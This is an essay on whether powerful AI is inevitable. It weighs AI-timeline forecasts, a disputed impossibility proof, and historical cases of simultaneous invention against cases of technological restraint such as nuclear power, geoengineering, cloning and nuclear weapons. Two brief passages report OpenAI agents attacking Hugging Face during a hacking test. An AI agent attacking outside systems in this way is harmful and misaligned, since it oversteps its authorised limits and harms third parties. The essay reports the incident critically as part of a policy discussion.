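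The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress has at least started. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

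That speedup matters more because research productivity across many fields has been halving about every 13 years, according to older work that Fisher and Severini cite. People therefore have to keep doing more research to maintain the same rate of progress. This is a good reason to expect technology to slow down as long as researchers are scarce. But if AI can do the research, the supply of researchers could grow much faster than their productivity falls.

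Some forecasters who expected fast progress have also been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their own scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. By November, they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario, so people who had dismissed the scenario in February as too fast would have had to change their minds within the year.

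### What the experts were asked

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. But only 31 percent of the people approached replied, and Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized. People who attend a conference on general AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

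*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of a much larger and broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Both estimates are conditional on the assumption that "science continues undisrupted".

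Grace and colleagues also asked about the full automation of labor, and respondents gave it an even chance of happening by 2116. Some gap makes sense, since a machine may be able to do a job long before an employer uses it, but 69 years is a long delay. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the question's framing, and report that different framings of a single definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

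They also collect forecasts that people have repeated or updated:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' even chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Median for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when computing power will suffice | about 2050 (in 2020) | about 2030 (with newer data) |

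The forecasts use different definitions, and Metaculus's is easier to meet than most. But all three moved earlier by more than a decade, so forecasters as a group had been underestimating the pace of progress. They could now be overcorrecting. An older analysis, based on little data, found that people tend to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years no matter when they are asked, and the 2023 forecast of 24 years falls within that range.

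In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by powerful AI, will arrive before 2028.

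Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speedup that AI developers say they get from AI gives mid-2028, and a fuller model that includes the effect of automation gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use figures about a single company, Anthropic, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and said the modeling might contain errors. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the METR report also influenced others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain skeptical.

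Even if the 2027 forecast is accurate, it doesn't support inevitability. Lifland and colleagues make it "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The 2047 date similarly assumes no disruption to science, and a worldwide ban on large training runs would surely count as one. Forecasts that assume no slowdown can't show that a slowdown would fail, just as survival rates for untreated patients can't show that a treatment doesn't work.

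A forecast with no stated condition combines two questions, how likely governments are to impose a slowdown and how much difference one would make. Suppose one forecaster sees a 90 percent chance of powerful AI by some date without a slowdown, a 30 percent chance with one, and a 20 percent chance that governments will impose one. Her overall forecast is 78 percent. A colleague who thinks a slowdown would make no difference could also say 78 percent. If a survey records only the total, readers can't tell which of them is right about whether governments can affect the outcome.

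Surveyors could fix this by also asking every expert for a forecast for a world in which governments try hard to slow AI down, but neither Müller and Bostrom nor Grace and colleagues reported one. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of roughly this kind. They think government officials have made little use of forecasts partly because officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether a particular decision would change that chance.

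*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, would grow if computing power grew more slowly. It assumes that the time horizon depends on computing power and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms also takes computing power because researchers have to run experiments. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, it projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the trend simply continues.

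This slowdown has commercial causes, and a treaty could cut computing power much further. The result suggests that limits on chips would delay the technology by years, which contradicts the claim that nobody can substantially slow it down. But the model excludes a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more hardware. The METR estimate makes that exclusion harder to accept than it was in 2025, so the delay may be shorter than four years.

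### A claimed proof that AGI is out of reach

Some critics go further than doubting the dates. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove mathematically that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. If the proof is correct, powerful AI is impossible for the foreseeable future and therefore not inevitable.

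They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data about human behavior and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each piece of data pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it, and she can draw as many pairs as she likes from a distribution *D*. For each situation, a set of behaviors *B*ₛ counts as human-like, out of a larger set *B* of possible behaviors. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

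Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of choosing a human-like behavior at random. The extra margin ε(*n*), where *n* measures the complexity of the situations, can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If two behaviors in a hundred are human-like, her program only has to do slightly better than 2 percent. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible. This task is called AI-by-Learning.

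To show that the task is hard, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples that each pair a string of bits *x* with a single bit *y*, together with a promise. Either a short, fast program can predict *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. The proof then runs as follows:

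1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human behavior.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.

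A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. No fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so there is none for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that only look human-like, and that claims of inevitable AGI are "false and misleading". They argue that no one can say a search is bound to succeed without at least having a practical way to carry it out.

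In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) explains that the mistake is in step 2. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can generate quickly, including one that uses encryption to make the answers look random. A method that learns human behavior need not work on those distributions, because human behavior has a great deal of structure that the method can use. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. So the proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't settle whether a fast method can learn what people do.

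Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behavior with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can practically learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter than average gray.

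One possible defense of the proof is that people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so some human behavior is unpredictable. Guerzhoy replies that an AI doesn't need to predict messages encrypted with a secret key missing from its data. People without the key can't predict them either, and nobody considers those people less intelligent for it. Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behavior and a demonstration that this particular pattern is hard to learn. It would also have to account for learning methods that happen to suit the pattern, as some neural networks suit photographs.

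Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. Even a repaired version might not rule out powerful AI, because the theorem is about behaving like a person, while powerful AI only has to do a person's work well. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because its proof was correct, whether or not any mathematician would have written it that way.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to be human-like, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. That point holds without their theorem, but it is much weaker than a proof of impossibility.

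### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Marxism was his main example, but Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also fits the description.

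The premise about knowledge is hard to refute, though it sounds too strong at first. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated it with the wheel. Someone who predicted its invention in full would have to explain what a wheel is, and would then have invented it. In the same way, no one can fully predict a future discovery without making it now.

But we can sometimes know that people will find something out without knowing what they will find. In 2025, nobody could have written down the key steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since that would have meant having the proof, but experts could still give odds on whether AI would solve a problem of that difficulty. The time horizon similarly tracks how much AI can do without identifying the ideas that make it possible. Popper allowed forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and said that his argument ruled out only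 predictions that new knowledge could upset.

His argument is therefore strong against a law that covers all of history but weak against a two-year forecast that depends mostly on money, chips and methods that already work. It also applies to skeptics who say that AGI needs several unknown breakthroughs that are decades away, because they too are predicting the growth of knowledge. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks has a similar problem. Fisher and Severini note that he accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism and then offers a better model of the long-run pattern of history himself.

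### Fast inventions and slow societies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, however quickly the methods improve. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them, and each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They avoid predicting particular breakthroughs. They reject technological determinism and think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it.

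Electricity is the best precedent for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, American factories did not become much more productive until two to four decades after they began to adopt it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release. That doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because people can try a chatbot in a minute, while to use AI a hospital or factory has to reorganize its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Four years is also too short to test a prediction about decades.

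The evidence from late 2026 is a bigger problem for another part of their case, the rejection of a fast takeoff, in which AI improves extremely quickly. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. But an AI company that uses its own models for research can develop and adopt new tools itself, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt them. If METR is right about Anthropic, this is already happening. A speedup of 1.7 falls short of a takeoff, but people who expect one had predicted this kind of early sign.

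Slow diffusion also offers little protection from systems that are dangerous before anyone sells them, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Criminals, who don't need regulators' approval, took up AI hacking tools within months. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about jobs and economic growth, which depend on businesses changing, even if they are wrong about what AI companies can build and what can go wrong inside those companies.

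Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence (Newport, 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). He thinks the world is "many, many key technical innovations away" from it, if it is possible at all, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story Silicon Valley has been telling since the 1960s, one that lets people avoid the technical details.

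Two months later, METR had estimated how much AI speeds up research at one of the two companies, and a language model had helped to settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Neither result shows that superintelligence is near, and Newport may well be right that it needs ideas nobody has had. But the number of missing ideas is no longer a good guide to how long it would take to find them. Ten years of research at the old pace would take about six years at 1.7 times that pace, and less if the speedup keeps growing.

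Newport makes a stronger case when he says that the harm is avoidable. He blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments in which OpenAI gave agents dangerous features and too few restrictions because it was desperate for progress on a hacking test. He argues that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI research in general, since systems that predict protein shapes or drive cars have little to do with giant language models. He wants outsiders to intervene because he doesn't expect these companies to reform themselves. Lifland and colleagues believe almost the opposite about superintelligence, but they also want someone to slow these companies down.

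## What the history of other technologies shows

People who think nobody can hold AI back point to inventions that several people made at about the same time, while people who want governments to try point to technologies that people could have developed but chose not to.

### Inventions that came twice

Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover rather than design the "tech tree", the order in which inventions build on each other. They cite inventions that different people made at about the same time. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank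 Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937.

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, from calculus to the typewriter, and asked whether inventions are inevitable. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261. He argued that multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

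To estimate how often inventions have rival inventors, the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he reports that 105 had some plausible parallel effort, even if only a description of a workable design. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports far fewer duplicates in ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance of someone else publishing it is 2 to 3 percent every year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20).

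These results are compatible, because important problems attract more people. Powerful AI is an extreme case of a goal that everyone knows is important, so Potter's figure is probably a better guide to it than Clancy's, and may even be too low. This is good evidence that no single inventor or company is necessary, just as Hall was not necessary for the world to have cheap aluminum.

Simultaneous invention helps forecast what happens by default, but it doesn't show that a society cannot decline a technology. Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. A law against telephones would have affected both men. Their case therefore offers very little evidence about what would happen if governments seriously tried to prevent a technology. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out any technology that several people thought of and all abandoned.

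Inventions don't always appear as soon as they become possible, either. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says the ingredients for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had also been available for decades before it was invented.

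AI has had such a delay too. Barnett and colleagues stress that GPT-4 came two years after the necessary computing power became available. But the journalist Garrison Lovely writes in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that the computing power for GPT-2, an earlier model, existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. People didn't know such a model was worth training. That kind of delay is unlikely to help anyone now, since investors and governments know that large models work.

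### Did isolated civilizations converge?

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies, although their ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently, and conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

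The wheel is a poor example of an inevitable technology. As Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, put wheels on small figures that may have been toys, but they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised, paved roads, including one more than sixty miles long, and carried their goods along them on foot.

The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no large animals to pull a cart. Drago doubts this, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas of South America had llamas, which can pull a cart. But Inca roads often climbed mountains by steps, and carts can't use steps that a llama carrying a pack climbs easily. Wheels may have been less useful in much of the Americas than in Europe.

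Both explanations count against Barnett and colleagues. If wheeled transport would have helped, a sophisticated society went without it for centuries after learning the principle. If it would not have helped, then local circumstances decide which technologies a society adopts, and we can't expect every society to adopt "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". The order did vary. The Aztecs ran a large state without iron tools, and the Incas ran a larger one without writing, keeping accounts on knotted cords.

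Barnett and colleagues could answer that convergence requires competition, and that the Aztecs lost their capital to Spain and its local allies two years after Cortés landed. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the argument from competition, and the history of isolated societies adds no support to it. AI developers are also among the least isolated inventors in history, since they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

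### Technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes inventions that people dropped because they didn't work. AI Impacts has studied three cases closely: nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials.

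Nuclear power is the easiest to study because similar countries made different choices. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy turned against it in a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring it back, 94 percent of voters voted against it. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last ones in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, some of them while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

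Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates what the United States lost as a result. Moving a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. It would also save $16 billion a year if nuclear power were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. The estimate assumes that American plants could be far cheaper than they are, perhaps as cheap as South Korea's. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the financial saving would almost disappear and the number of deaths prevented would fall to about 2,000 a year, which is still a lot for a rich democracy to give up.

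Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint was easy because coal and gas were available. They are partly right, but a choice that leads to thousands of deaths is hard to describe as easy. Restraint of this kind can also end, as it did when Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out in 2025.

Solar geoengineering has no equally fast substitute. The idea is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere so that less sunlight warms the Earth. In his companion study of it, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. A large country could gain tens of billions of dollars a year by itself. Yet no country has done it, and opponents have stopped even small experiments:

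- British researchers canceled a balloon test in 2012.
- A Harvard team called off a test flight in northern Sweden in 2021, after Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024.
- The city council of Alameda, California, stopped an experiment in 2024 that sprayed sea-salt particles from the deck of an old aircraft carrier.

Opposition to solar geoengineering has weakened, however. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when a prominent researcher broke with them, and the number of papers soon multiplied. An American start-up has released small balloons of sulfur dioxide since 2022, and a British government agency announced funding for outdoor experiments in 2025. Governments may also become more tempted to use the technology as the planet warms.

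In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Rick Korzekwa writes in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until companies had tested several by the usual methods and regulators had approved them. Korzekwa blames incentives, arguing that people punish regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

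He also gives the best reason to doubt all three cases: the benefits were spread so widely that hardly anyone could have captured them. A vaccine company that can already sell every dose it makes gains little from the lives it would save by selling a month earlier. He can't tell whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The estimates of the total benefit are rough too. He writes that challenge trials might have saved "many thousands" of lives, whereas AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists a loss of 100,000 to a million. So these cases show that societies will give up enormous benefits, but are weaker evidence that companies will turn down enormous profits.

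Grace adds many examples. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for instance, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought."

### Changing human beings, and making mirror life

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by much the same method, so human cloning is probably feasible. But nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human.

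Scientists came closer to editing the human germline, which means making genetic changes that people pass on to their children. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China was competing hard with the United States in biotechnology, but it punished the scientist whose work had put it ahead. The Guardian reported in July 2025 that he was still the only scientist known to have genetically engineered human beings. Later that year, American start-ups announced plans to research embryo editing, so the taboo may not last.

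Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a counterexample but think it is too slow to matter, because a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. Embryo editing is just as slow. Both cases show that countries can converge on restraint without a binding worldwide treaty, but they are weak evidence about a technology that could change the balance of power in two years.

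Mirror life is a case of restraint before the technology exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making mirror bacteria was at least ten years away. Some of them had been working toward a mirror cell and gave it up.

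Now is a good time to stop work on mirror bacteria, since no company sells them and no army has them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread. Innovation requires capital, educated people and the prospect of profit, and countries that defy international norms usually have trouble securing all three. Copying an existing design is much easier. But the restraint on mirror bacteria has lasted only two years and concerns something nobody can make yet, and AI passed this early stage long ago.

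### When restraint failed

Barnett and colleagues list several failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for officials, but its policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

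In each of these cases, a few governments tried to keep something that already existed from people who wanted it. This resembles an American attempt to keep advanced AI from China more than an agreement by both countries not to build it. The encryption case also shows how hard it is to control anything people can copy for free, which is a serious problem with AI models whose developers have published the weights.

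The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention is more troubling, because the convention was an agreement among rivals. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969. The convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was not until 1992 that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility.

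The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a system of inspections. The Soviet Union violated it for almost all of its first two decades, and rival states could not prove it. This is discouraging for proposals for an AI treaty based on promises alone. However, the United States kept its main commitment and did not restart its weapons program, and no country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since the Second World War. Countries may not have given up much military advantage, though, because biological weapons are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops.

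### The bomb that both sides cite

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because nothing else can do what these weapons do. Many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But Lovely argues that nuclear weapons show humanity can control technology, since most countries that began or considered a nuclear program gave it up.

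In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them.

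Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, but they did act. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and international inspectors checked their reactors. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programs. Nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs otherwise. Some would surely have decided that the weapons were too expensive or that they had no enemy that justified building them.

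The countries that acquired nuclear weapons after 1963 mostly had dangerous enemies and no ally they fully trusted. Barnett and colleagues would expect restraint to fail under those conditions. West Germany and Japan were rich, technically advanced and close to the Soviet Union, but they did not build nuclear weapons. Diplomacy had created a substitute that engineering could not, because American protection gave them much of the security that a bomb would have provided.

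All of this success came after the first bomb. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Some physicists had agreed to withhold results that might help Germany, but nobody prevented the bomb's invention or first use.

Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who doubts that even the atomic bomb was inevitable. If the United States had not built it during the war, Zelikow says, it is unclear "when or possibly even if" anyone would have. His doubt about the date is plausible. The project cost about $2 billion, and without the mistaken fear that Germany was ahead, it's hard to imagine Congress paying that in peacetime for something that might not work. His doubt that anyone would ever have built a bomb is harder to accept. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all began research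 on one during the war, and several of them would probably have gone back to it.

The lesson of this history for AI depends on what the main danger is. If the first superintelligence could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, limiting the number of countries that have one would come too late. If the main danger is misuse, which grows with the number of people who have the technology, the fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is an encouraging precedent.

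Countries with nuclear weapons have also declined to build some types of them. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. But an army that can already destroy every city gains little from a larger bomb, so these weapons were easier to refuse than the original bomb. The world's stock of warheads is now less than 20 percent of its 1986 peak, a drop Lovely credits largely to international agreements.

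### Where AI fits

The table compares the main cases. The entries are judgments, and several are disputable.

| | Cloning and embryo editing | Nuclear power | Solar geoengineering | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of advantage** | Small | Moderate | Very large, but shared | Doubtful | Very large | Possibly the largest |
| **Speed of advantage** | Decades | Years | Months to years | Days to weeks | Immediate | Disputed |
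| **Substitutes** | Ordinary reproduction | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Cutting emissions, slowly | Other weapons | A nuclear ally | Narrower AI, human work |
| **Cost** | Low | Billions per plant | Billions a year | Fairly low | Billions | Very high at first, low to copy |
| **Detection** | Hard | Easy | Easy at full scale | Hard | Fairly easy | Easy to see data centers, hard to see their purpose |
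| **Length of restraint** | Since 1997, with one known breach | Since 1990 in Italy | Decades | Since 1975, with a huge breach | None before first use; most states since 1970 | No lasting halt |

The strongest reason to think AI will be harder to restrain than other technologies is the size and speed of its payoff to developers. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, much sooner than it could with a nuclear plant. Korzekwa also expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create than nuclear plant builders did. Geoengineering is an example of people passing up a large and fast benefit, but it would not have made any company rich.

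Grace answers that an AI that destroyed its owners would be worth nothing to them. She compares it to machines that people could easily build but never do, because they have no use for them. On this view, how much developers stand to gain depends on whether the system is safe, and those who understood the danger would feel little temptation to build it. But developers may not understand the danger, or may each believe that their own system will be safe.

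A ban on powerful AI would still let people use existing chatbots and specialized systems for medicine or science as substitutes. Lovely compares this with fossil fuels, which supply 82 percent of the world's energy. Governments are trying to replace them even though the economy depends on them, whereas nobody yet depends on powerful AI. Barnett and colleagues would reply that full automation eventually outcompetes partial substitutes, and an army whose rival has a much better system might agree.

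Cost and detection favor restraint more than people often assume. Lovely writes that building the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips from an industry with very few suppliers, and that rules could apply only to companies able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. AI resembles enriched uranium in this respect. But Korzekwa notes that inspectors may struggle to tell whether a data center is training an AI or updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is unmistakable. Training also gets cheaper, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives, so hardware controls work best before a model exists and weaken over time.

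In a Verfassungsblog essay defending restraint, Maas concedes that AI lacks many of the features that made past restraint easier. Countries tended to abandon projects that were far from completion, had no profitable uses along the way, and belonged to a single institution. Many companies compete to develop AI, and they sell products at every stage. Thousands of researchers have already built careers in the field, so a taboo like the one on geoengineering would be hard to establish now.

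Korzekwa also argues that nuclear power and AI differ in how much failure the world can tolerate. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy as successful as nuclear regulation would still not be enough.

### How far to trust the record

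People remember inventions better than decisions not to invent. Most people have heard of the atomic bomb, but few know that the United States worked on nuclear-powered aircraft, or that the Soviet Union considered and rejected an early version of the internet. Maas found about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and he suspects many others left no clear records. Anyone who judges from famous examples will therefore underestimate how often people hold back.

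Lists of cases of restraint have the opposite bias. Researchers went looking for these cases, and they have no count of the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Without that count, we can't calculate a success rate from the 160 cases, just as Ogburn and Thomas could not calculate a rate of multiple invention from their list. Many of the cases may also have little to do with restraint. Maas mentions that American drivers came to think of gasoline cars as more masculine than electric ones, but early batteries were also heavy and weak. He acknowledges that it is often hard to work out why people abandoned a technology, and that many of his candidates need much more study.

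The conclusion depends heavily on which technologies are compared with AI. Barnett and colleagues set aside technologies without a quick, overwhelming advantage, which removes most of the cases where restraint succeeded. Their critics include cloning and giant bombs, which hardly anyone badly wanted. A fairer test would have one group of people rate how tempting each technology looked at the time, without knowing what happened, and another group record whether it was developed. AI Impacts has done part of this work by estimating the value that people gave up in three cases, which are too few to reveal a pattern.

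The periods of restraint are also short. If the chance of someone producing a cloned baby were 2 percent a year, there would be a 56 percent chance of seeing none in the 29 years since Dolly was announced, but an 87 percent chance of at least one within a century. The record so far is therefore consistent with a lasting taboo, but also with one that will probably break within a century. Japan's rulers kept tight control of firearms for about 250 years. Maas calls this a ban, though some historians think it was looser than that. The rulers could maintain it while they faced no serious foreign threat, but American warships arrived in 1853.

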